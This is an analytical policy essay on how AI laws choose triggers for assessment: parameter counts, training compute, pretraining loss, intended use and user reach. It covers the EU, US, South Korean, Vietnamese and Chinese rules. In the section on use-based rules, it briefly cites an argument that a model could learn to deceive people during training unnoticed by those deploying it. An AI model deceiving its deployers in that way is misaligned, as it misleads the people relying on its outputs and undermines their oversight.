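An inspector with access to the weight files can count the parameters without running the model. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* explains how to do this for safetensors, a common file format. The first eight bytes of a file give the length of a header, which lists every tensor (a grid of numbers) with its dimensions and number format. The inspector multiplies the dimensions of each tensor and adds up the results. A tensor of 7,168 by 2,048, for example, contributes 14,680,064 parameters. A short program can fetch the header alone, without downloading the weights.

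The first total may need correcting, because a file can include numbers that are not parameters. For the model GPT-NeoX-20B, Hugging Face lists 20,554,568,208 numbers in a 16-bit format and another 184,549,376 in an 8-bit format. The 8-bit numbers make up 44 masks of 2,048 by 2,048, one for each of the model's layers, which stop the model from looking ahead in a text. Training never adjusts these masks, so they are not parameters. The total can also be too low. If a file packs two 4-bit parameters into each 8-bit number, the header lists half as many numbers as there are parameters. Comparing the tensors with the model's declared design should expose both mistakes.

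An inspector can also check the parameter count against the file size, but only if they know the precision, meaning the number of bits per parameter. The size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with 100 billion parameters takes 200 GB at 16 bits and 50 GB at 4 bits.

Estimating a model's parameter count from its file size can go badly wrong if the precision is a guess. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 116.8 billion parameters, and its main file is 60.8 GiB, or about 65 GB. OpenAI stored the expert parameters, about 114.7 billion, at 4.25 bits each, which takes 60.9 GB. The other 2.1 billion take 4.2 GB at 16 bits each. Assuming 16 bits for every parameter would give an estimate of only 33 billion.

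Estimating from download size can also give the wrong parameter count. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page on Hugging Face lists 196 GB of files, apparently because it holds three versions of the model. The model has 117 billion parameters, but an inspector who assumed the files held a single version at 16 bits per parameter would calculate 98 billion, just below a 100-billion threshold.

### When the weights are secret

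Developers normally keep an open-weight model's weights private until release, so a pre-deployment rule cannot depend on public downloads. Outsiders may also now have to wait longer for the weights. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that MiniMax, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have begun to hold back the weights of their most advanced models for security reasons.

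The simplest evidence of a model's parameter count is a declaration by its developer, with penalties for lying. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form on which developers enter the total number of parameters to at least two significant figures. That may be too imprecise near a threshold, since 99.6 billion rounds to 100 billion. The EU's AI Office gets the exact entry only if it requests it, while national authorities and companies that build on the model get only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) list its powers to demand information, evaluate models and require measures such as recalling a model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

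An inspector can check a declaration without taking the weights away, for example by running the counting program on the developer's own machines and keeping only the result and a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash lets the inspector confirm later that a file is the one they counted, but it does not prove that the public service runs on that file. To check this, the inspector can ask the counted model and the service the same questions, with random variation switched off as far as possible, and compare the answers. Differences in hardware and software can change some answers, so a mismatch would justify further inquiry before any penalty.

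Without access to a model, outsiders can do little more than estimate its parameter count. The speed and price of a service are weak evidence because they also depend on its chips, discounts and number of users, and they are likely to reflect active parameters more than the total. Heim and Koessler rate the external verifiability of parameter counts as high, but for a secret model that holds only if the developer gives the verifier access.

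### Choosing the number

A drafter should start with the models that the rule ought to cover and write down why each one belongs there. The reason might be a worrying test result or an incident, but using size alone would make the exercise circular. Heim and Koessler describe three positions for a compute threshold, which also apply to a parameter threshold. A threshold above today's most advanced models covers only future ones and may miss some that are already risky. A threshold level with them also covers current models that show warning signs. A threshold below them gives a margin of safety but means reviewing more models that turn out to be harmless.

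The next step is to use the chosen counting rule to list the models just above and below a possible threshold. If the threshold is 100 billion total parameters, gpt-oss-120b is the sort of model to examine closely. If nobody can explain why it needs a review when a similar model with 95 billion parameters does not, the threshold may still be useful, but only as an administrative convenience.

The drafter can then count the errors. In an invented example, a country has 40 models, of which 6 are dangerous enough to need review. A line at 100 billion catches 20 models, including 4 of the 6. That means 16 false alarms and 2 misses. Only 20 percent of the reviews are necessary, and the line finds 67 percent of the dangerous models. Here is how it might compare with two other lines, also invented:

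| Line | Models caught | Dangerous models caught | False alarms | Misses | Necessary reviews | Dangerous models found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 30 | 5 | 25 | 1 | 17% | 83% |
| 100 billion | 20 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 20% | 67% |
| 300 billion | 10 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 30% | 50% |

Lowering the threshold from 100 billion to 50 billion parameters adds ten reviews and catches one additional dangerous model. At $1 million per review, including the cost of delay, the change is worthwhile if catching that model prevents more than $10 million of expected harm. It probably would be worthwhile for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

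The total also can't exceed the number of reviews officials can carry out. Suppose the office in the example can do 12 full reviews a year and all 20 models arrive in the same year. It could raise the line to 300 billion, but then it would miss a third dangerous model. It would usually do better to give all 20 a short check, then fully review those that look most worrying, because the short check can use evidence other than size.

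The example assumes that someone already knows which six models are dangerous. In practice, officials who review only the models above the line may not learn that they missed a dangerous one until it causes harm. They should also review a few randomly chosen models from below the line. In the example, two of the 20 models below the line are dangerous, so a random sample of five has about a 45 percent chance of including at least one of them. Repeated samples would give a rough estimate of how many dangerous models fall below the line.

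Finally, the rule needs a fixed date for revising the number, because the largest open-weight models have grown quickly. Kimi K2 had 1.04 trillion parameters in July 2025, and Ma gives 2.7 trillion for MiniMax's M4, announced in December 2026. The European Commission promises to review its guidelines "as soon as it becomes necessary", which sets no deadline. Heim and Koessler recommend checking at least every couple of months whether a compute threshold needs to change. That would be too often for a legislature but manageable for a regulator that can adjust the figure itself.

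The threshold could instead move automatically, for example by staying at one-tenth of the size of the largest known model. It would then rise from 104 billion parameters to 280 billion when Kimi K3 replaced Kimi K2 as the largest. gpt-oss-120b would no longer need a review, although the model itself had not changed. A developer could also raise the threshold for everyone by releasing a very large but useless model. A fixed number with a date for revision avoids both problems.

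### Designing around the line

A size threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. If the threshold is 100 billion parameters, a model with 99 billion may be the smaller model that the rule encouraged, or it may be about as dangerous as one with 101 billion. The law could let officials require assessment of models in a band below the threshold, such as 80 to 100 billion, when test results or other evidence justify it. Developers would then gain less by making a model slightly smaller to avoid assessment, but they would also be less certain which models need it.

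A threshold based on active parameters would be particularly easy to evade. Kimi K3 sends each token through 16 of 896 experts and has 104 billion active parameters. Nearly all its 2.8 trillion parameters are in the experts, so each of the 16 accounts for roughly 3 billion active parameters. The developer could lower the count to about 98 billion by using 14 experts, probably with some loss of quality, and then switch back to 16 after the check. Counting total parameters would prevent this, because the total doesn't depend on how many experts each token uses.

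A company could also split a product between two 80-billion-parameter models that pass requests to each other, and assign each to a different subsidiary. A count of all the distinct weights behind the product would include both models, provided the law treats companies under common control as one provider.

A developer could also avoid the assessment by releasing a model with 90 billion parameters and adding more experts in a later update. The rules should therefore require a new count with every update that changes the weights. Developers who follow the EU's code already have to keep their model documentation up to date and keep earlier versions of it for ten years after the model reaches the market, so officials could compare the versions.

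Pruning and distillation let a developer keep a large model in-house and offer only a smaller version. A rule can address pruning by using the parameter count from before the model was pruned. For distillation, the rule could require developers to name the teacher model, and apply the teacher's count only when the same company controls both models and built the smaller one to reproduce the larger one's general abilities. Officials would need training records to check this, and they would still have to argue over what counts as "general abilities". On the EU form, developers are asked to list the earlier models from which they made a modified or fine-tuned model, but the wording does not clearly cover distillation.

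Heim and Koessler rate the difficulty of circumventing a parameter count as medium. Careful drafting can stop developers from hiding parameters, but developers can also make a model more capable without adding any. They can pass each token through the same layers twice, which roughly doubles the model's computation, or train a 90-billion-parameter model on far more text. In both cases, the count would be accurate and the model would still be below the threshold.

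## Parameter thresholds and compute thresholds compared

Training a model on ten times as much text leaves its parameter count unchanged but multiplies its training compute by ten. Lawmakers in the EU, California and South Korea have set their size thresholds in training compute, which depends on both the size of the model and the amount of text. Training compute is also an incomplete measure, and it has become less complete since lawmakers chose their figures.

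### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *C* is training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training run.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous layer and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the network from the error in the output. This takes about four more operations per parameter, because each layer needs two further calculations of the same size, one to work out how its parameters should change and one to pass the error back to the layer before.

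The formula ignores the compute used to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text that the model reads at once. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore limit it to models with many more parameters than one-twelfth of that length in tokens. Every modern language model easily meets this condition. The 2020 paper that the guidelines cite applies the condition to the width of the model's layers instead, and long passages can fail to meet it. Kimi K2's layers are 7,168 numbers wide, so the formula starts to underestimate compute for passages approaching 86,000 tokens.

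For a mixture-of-experts model, *P* should count only the active parameters, since the skipped experts aren't used to process a token. The Commission defines *P* as total parameters, but it offers the formula only for dense models. Applying it to DeepSeek-V3's total of 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an overestimate by a factor of about 18.

A developer can also calculate compute from its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission's example uses NVIDIA's H100 chip, which has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes it achieves half of that. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would take about 23 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

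The table applies the formula to five models with published figures. Most are old by now, and they are here only for the arithmetic.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Above 100 billion parameters | Above 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 175 | 0.3 | 3.2 × 10²³ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 8 | 15 | 7.2 × 10²³ | No | No |
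| Kimi K2 | 1,040 | 32.6 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 405 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |

A threshold of 100 billion total parameters covers every model except Llama 3.1 8B, which took more than twice as much compute to train as GPT-3. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers only Llama 3.1 405B.

For models from 2026, we can use the formula and published parameter counts to estimate how many training tokens a model would need to reach a compute threshold. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about that much text two years earlier, so Kimi K3 has probably passed this threshold. A.X K2, the South Korean model with 33 billion active parameters, would need 51 trillion tokens, and K2-Horizon-375B would need 72 trillion. To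 reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in South Korean law, A.X K2 would need about 500 trillion tokens, and Kimi K3 would need 160 trillion despite having 2.8 trillion parameters in total.

### Size, data and scaling laws

The case for either measure rests on scaling laws, formulas fitted to many training runs that predict how a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as the model grows. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, found that loss fell smoothly as parameters, data and compute increased. It recommended spending most of any extra compute on size. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much text. GPT-3, released the same year, had 175 billion parameters and fewer than two training tokens for each.

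Parameter count was a fair stand-in for compute while developers followed that advice. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned it, finding that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind had used for Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla consistently did better than Gopher, although a threshold based on parameters would treat it as a much smaller model.

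Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss *L*:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *P*⁰·³⁴ + 410.7 / *D*⁰·²⁸

The 1.69 is error that no model of this kind could remove, the middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as the data grows. The formula gives an error of 2.00 for GPT-3 and 1.95 for Llama 3.1 8B. The constants are too uncertain to rank two models this close, but the formula shows no clear advantage for GPT-3 even though it has 22 times as many parameters. In practice the smaller model is much better, partly because developers had learned to choose better training text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 67 percent and GPT-3 about 44 percent.

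Compute can also be misleading. The Commission's examples include a 3.8-billion-parameter model trained with 7.5 × 10²² FLOP and a 600-million-parameter model trained with 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The smaller model used more compute because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, eleven times as many as the larger one. But such a small model gains little from so much text. The formula predicts a worse loss for it (2.18) than for the larger model (2.04), so the parameter count would be the better guide in this case.

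Developers often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter. Because this ratio varies, no single parameter count corresponds to a given compute threshold. A dense model trained on 20 tokens per parameter reaches 10²⁵ FLOP at about 290 billion parameters, while one trained on 1,875 reaches it at about 30 billion.

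### Compute thresholds in law

The EU uses training compute to decide which models count as general-purpose and which of those it presumes pose systemic risk. Every other threshold in the table comes from the United States or South Korea.

| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | What crossing it leads to | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Treatment as a general-purpose model | In use, not binding on providers |
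| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10²⁶ | Export controls on model weights | Dropped in May 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Safety and transparency duties | In force since January 2026 |
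| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Safety and transparency duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶, set by decree | Risk assessment and management | In force since January 2026 |

#### The EU's marker for general-purpose models

The AI Act recital that mentions a billion parameters also mentions "a large amount of data". The Commission could have set separate thresholds for parameters and data, but it chose compute because compute combines both in one number and providers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and says it will keep looking for other criteria, especially ones that suit smaller companies.

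The European Commission settled on 10²³ FLOP by looking at eight models with roughly a billion parameters, whose training had taken between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The consultation draft had suggested 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smaller models in its draft, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, were not typical of those the AI Act should cover. The higher figure still covers many models. When the guidelines came out in July 2025, The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be.

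The marker is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below the compute threshold can still qualify as general-purpose. A chess program fails the test because of what it produces, however much compute was used to train it.

#### The presumption of systemic risk

At 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider's obligations are heavier. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Because developers book their chips in advance, the Commission expects a compute estimate before the main training run begins. It can therefore learn about a model months before anyone could test it. The provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, including before key decisions such as release. A compute threshold can thus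 trigger an assessment under EU law, which no parameter threshold does by itself.

The provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. That standard rises as AI improves, so a model just above 10²⁵ FLOP has a better case in 2026 than it would have had in 2024. Citing safeguards does not help, because the Commission regards them as ways of managing the risk, and the provider's duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. This procedure can exempt models that the threshold wrongly includes, and the Commission can also designate models that fall below the threshold but should be covered. Both corrections would be even more necessary with a parameter threshold.

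#### The United States and South Korea

Biden's executive order set 10²⁶ FLOP as an interim trigger for reporting. The order is no longer in force, but California and New York adopted the same figure to define frontier models. Both states reserve their heaviest duties for developers above a revenue limit. California also counts compute that the developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither state requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

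South Korea's law requires developers whose systems exceed the threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. The threshold is so high that the country's own largest open-weight models are likely to stay below it for some time.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for compute. They argue that it tracks risk because models trained with more compute tend to have lower loss and be more capable, and people rely more heavily on capable models and can misuse them in more ways. Compute is easy to calculate, and developers can estimate it before training. A company that rents out chips can confirm how many a developer used without seeing the model. Training cost also rises with compute, so a threshold mostly exempts developers with little money. Parameter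 counts share some of these features, but a developer can use as much compute as it likes in training without changing the parameter count.

Heim and Koessler want compute to determine who must notify the authorities and test a model. They do not want it to determine which safeguards the model finally needs, except as a precaution that officials can lift if testing shows it was unnecessary.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. She pointed out that smaller models regularly outperform larger, older ones, that developers can improve a model in many ways after the main training run, and that nobody can reliably predict from compute which abilities a model will have. The US and EU figures were also so high that they missed nearly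 all the models then in use, including ones already causing harm. If governments used thresholds anyway, she wanted them to adjust the thresholds as the field changed and combine them with other measures of risk.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. They argue that a first filter has to be easy to apply and available early, which rules out capability tests and user numbers, and that other laws can deal with the harms of smaller models. They expect better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and risk only gradually, leaving regulators time to adjust.

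The reply that compute only triggers a closer look works well against the complaint that compute cannot predict particular dangers, since the closer look is supposed to find them. It is less convincing for a dangerous model that never triggers the closer look. How often that happens depends on how much capability developers can add without adding training compute, and since 2024 they have been able to add a good deal.

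### What training compute leaves out

#### Better data and algorithms

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the progress that came from better training data from the progress that came from better model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained models using different combinations of the two. They could not compare loss fairly across different training texts, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed to reach the same results by a factor of 12, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

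If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute needed for the same result in 2019. A model that once needed 10²⁵ FLOP would need 2.3 × 10²³, well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The experiments went up only to 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of that threshold, so the ratio for large models could be quite different. A parameter count doesn't reflect better data either.

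#### Distillation

When a large model generates private text to train a small, distilled model, the EU's rules require the provider to count the compute used to generate that text, including any discarded text, towards the small model's total. The provider can leave out the compute used to train the large model.

Suppose that Llama 3.1 405B writes one trillion tokens to help train a model like Llama 3.1 8B. Generating each token takes only the two forward operations per parameter, so the text requires 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The small model's own training adds 7.2 × 10²³, for a total of 1.5 × 10²⁴, far below the EU's threshold. Including the large model's training would raise the total to 3.9 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The first total probably understates what the small model could learn to do, and the second greatly overstates it. A parameter threshold also has difficulty accounting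 for the large model's contribution.

#### Reinforcement learning

After the main run on text, called pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for solving problems correctly. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. Later training usually took about 1 percent as much compute, and at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew of, and developers repeat it so often that constantly recalculating the total would be impractical. They accepted that improvements after pretraining could raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

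They were writing before the spread of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes the gap largely to reinforcement learning. Counting only pretraining compute would now be a mistake, so the EU and California are right to include the later stages. However, adding the totals together gives an operation in reinforcement learning the same weight as one in pretraining, though it may add much more capability.

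#### Compute spent at use

A model can also do better if it reasons for longer on each question. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes roughly a hundred times as much compute as one with 1,000. Another method is to run many copies of the model and keep the best answer. Neither method changes the parameter count or the training compute, and a provider can raise the limit on a model's reasoning long after any assessment triggered by size.

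### How many models the thresholds will catch

As training runs grow, a fixed compute threshold covers more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP (90 percent range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ FLOP (45 to 148) released by the end of 2028. In April 2025 the counts were about 30 and 2.

Kumar and Manning first projected the world's total AI compute. They used a growth rate of 4.1 times a year, an average of the 3.4 suggested by one source and the 6.3 in the historical record, with the lower figure given three times the weight. They assumed that 40 percent of the compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided that training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 296 models from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about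 90 percent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They ran the projection many times with different assumptions, including the largest model's share of each year's total.

That last assumption matters a great deal. If one model takes half the year's training compute, at most two models can be that large, but if it takes 5 percent, there could be 20. The historical data also come from a list of notable models that omits many less prominent ones, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high. But some of the models will never reach the EU market, and the AI Act may not apply to others.

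If the number of models grew at a constant percentage rate from April 2025 to the forecast medians, about 60 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and 10 would exceed 10²⁶ by December 2026. These counts are estimates, because developers often keep their training figures secret. Epoch AI, whose database Kumar and Manning used, lists a confidence rating alongside training compute in its table of models. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and that list would be a better check on the forecast for the European market.

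A regulator planning its staff should allow for this growth even if the exact medians prove wrong. An office that could review 30 models thoroughly would face more than five times as many under the median forecast. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold set at one-tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. It covered a median of 14 to 16 new models a year throughout. That workload would be manageable, but the threshold would have the same drawbacks as a parameter threshold tied to the largest model.

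### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

A threshold could use loss, which is closer to capability than either parameters or compute. In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same unseen text from the company's own code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers use the measure to compare models and set common safety standards.

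*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms to calculate loss, the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token rises by about 17 percent a year at the later pace, compared with about 2 percent before.

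For compute thresholds, why OpenAI's models improved matters more than how fast they did. If OpenAI used more compute, the thresholds would catch the models as intended. If it found better methods, other developers could eventually build similar models with less compute, and the thresholds would miss more of them. A forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation that combines the two. It says OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem in about March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If that is right, the rapid improvement is OpenAI catching up and may not last.

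The break might also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that the sample of unseen text is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The same figures show little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. A threshold based on loss would have missed the large gains in capability over that period, nearly all of which Mowshowitz attributes to training after pretraining.

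Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same criticism in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not cover reinforcement learning. Limits on loss would therefore push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, as Lorica notes in summarising Anthropic's position.

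Loss is also easy to manipulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give any Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its measured loss would be infinite. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but detecting subtler versions would take skilled people with access to the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss, run by a neutral third party, as part of a plan to slow development.

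Loss has a more basic drawback as a trigger for assessment, because a developer can only forecast it until training is well under way. It would work better as a second check. If a model's loss turned out much lower than expected from its compute, officials could ask for a full review even though the model was below the threshold.

### Checking, evading and updating the thresholds

Compute predicts capability better than parameter count does in most cases, but it is harder to check. An inspector can count a model's parameters exactly from its weights, but the weights don't record how many tokens the developer trained it on, which is needed to calculate compute. The EU also allows compute estimates to be off by 30 percent, so a provider could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. To check a reported figure, officials need training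 logs or records from whoever owned the chips.

If a model is secret, outsiders cannot count its parameters, but a cloud company's billing records show roughly how much compute the developer could have used. For an open-weight model from a foreign developer, whom officials may have no power to question, the parameter count could be the only reliable figure they have.

Developers usually sacrifice more performance by evading a compute threshold than by evading a parameter threshold, because cutting training compute normally makes a model worse. A provider could still get round the EU's rules by publishing its synthetic data, because the compute used to generate publicly accessible data does not count. It could also describe useful training runs as failed experiments, which the rules exclude. Splitting the training between two models and merging them afterwards would not work, because the Commission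 counts the compute used for both.

Companies that modify someone else's model may not know how much compute went into the original. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, they can then use one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for becoming the provider of a model with systemic risk. That is far more compute than most of them will ever use, so a company that removed a model's safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning would stay below the threshold.

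Both kinds of threshold go out of date, and no one can say in advance whether they should be raised or lowered. Heim and Koessler list better algorithms as a reason to lower a compute threshold, because dangerous capabilities then take less compute. Reasons to raise it include evidence that models just above the threshold are harmless, and falling prices that let small companies train models above it. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $11 million, which a well-funded start-up can already afford.

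Parameter thresholds are also sensitive to changes in model architecture. After the move to mixture-of-experts designs, a parameter rule written in 2020 would have been ambiguous about whether to count all of a model's parameters or only those active for each token. The formula for estimating training compute needed only one change, which was to use the active parameter count instead of the total.

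Training compute is therefore the better main trigger, provided that the total includes compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating private data. Total parameters would be a sensible fallback. A law could require developers to document their compute and, if they cannot, presume that any model above, say, 100 billion total parameters has exceeded the compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3's developer could then avoid a review by producing its training records, while a developer of a similarly large model who had kept no records would have to undergo one.

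## Adding triggers based on use, reach, developer and tested capability

A law that relied on training compute would still not cover the hospital's 41-parameter triage model or a mid-sized model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks, and it might not cover a modest-sized chatbot with tens of millions of users. Lawmakers can cover such systems by adding triggers based on what a system is for, how many people use it, who developed it or how it performs in tests.

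### Use

The EU's AI Act has two routes to high-risk status. One covers AI in products that already face safety rules, such as surgical robots. The other covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including recruitment. To check whether its system is on that list, a provider only has to know what the system is for.

Small differences in what a tool does can still decide whether it is high-risk. In the European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, a tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it, because they rely on its rankings. A tool that only sorts the information in CVs into a searchable database is exempt, as is one that schedules interviews. A tool that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording falls outside the recruitment entry altogether. A software update could therefore change a product's legal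 status. If the maker of the CV database added a button to find the five best candidates, the product would start ranking people and lose its exemption.

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, says the burden was heavier than expected because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

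Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU has only gained time, because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding. That criticism concerns the duties more than the trigger. In 2024 the EU had a list of high-risk uses but no agreed standards for what providers of those systems should do.

Vietnam's trigger is less precise but has been in force since March 2026. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts systems into three levels of risk based on their effect on rights, safety and security, their sector, their range of users and the scale of their impact. Providers classify their own systems before putting them into service, and notify the science ministry if the risk is medium or high.

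High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the law's requirements, before anyone may use them. The Prime Minister lists the systems that an outside body must certify, and providers can assess their other high-risk systems themselves. Model size is not among the criteria, and providers do not have to disclose "parameter sets" when they explain a high-risk system. If officials added a size trigger, they might have to rely on the provider's own parameter count.

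China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. This criterion comes from 2018 rules on internet services, which list forums, chat groups, short video and live streaming, among others. The 2018 rules also require an assessment when a large rise in users changes a service's influence. A public chatbot can plausibly meet the public-opinion criterion whatever the size of its model. A company's internal hiring tool probably would not, even if it ranked applicants unfairly. The wording is vague, so a cautious provider would file if in doubt.

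In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that use-based rules can burden far more people than rules for developers. Their main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that required risk plans and impact assessments for AI with a material effect on access to jobs or services. They think an employer might have had to write a risk plan and an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. The employer in their example is a small business, which they acknowledge the bill exempted, but the argument works for a larger one. The EU's exemptions for narrow procedural tasks remove some of this burden.

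Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a model would learn to deceive people during training, and an employer or hospital using it would have little chance of noticing. Legislators also cannot list uses that nobody has thought of yet.

### Reach

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes harms that depend on a model having many users and do not require it to be especially capable. A chatbot might tend to argue against AI regulation, reinforce gender stereotypes in stories or give misleading answers about climate change. If it changed the mind of one user in a thousand, it would affect three people if it had 3,000 users and 30,000 people if it had 30 million.

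Röttger and colleagues think these harms are less severe than those from the most capable models but are almost certainly happening already. They define reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly. They exclude people who only read an article the model wrote, since otherwise the major models would reach almost every internet user.

Each month, providers would report how many users sent a model more than a minimum number of requests. Most providers probably track this already. Companies that build apps on someone else's model would report their own users, because a single customer of the model's provider may serve millions of people. Röttger and colleagues expect a reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of providers, and a separate trigger in the millions. They prefer user counts to revenue or staff size because a small company can have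 a very large audience.

The user count leaves out people who run an open-weight model on their own machines, and download figures are a poor substitute because they don't show how many people use the model. An unreleased model has no users to count, but a law could use the audience of the service that the model will join. If a company is about to put a new model into a chatbot with 30 million users, officials could use that figure instead of waiting to see whether the model becomes popular.

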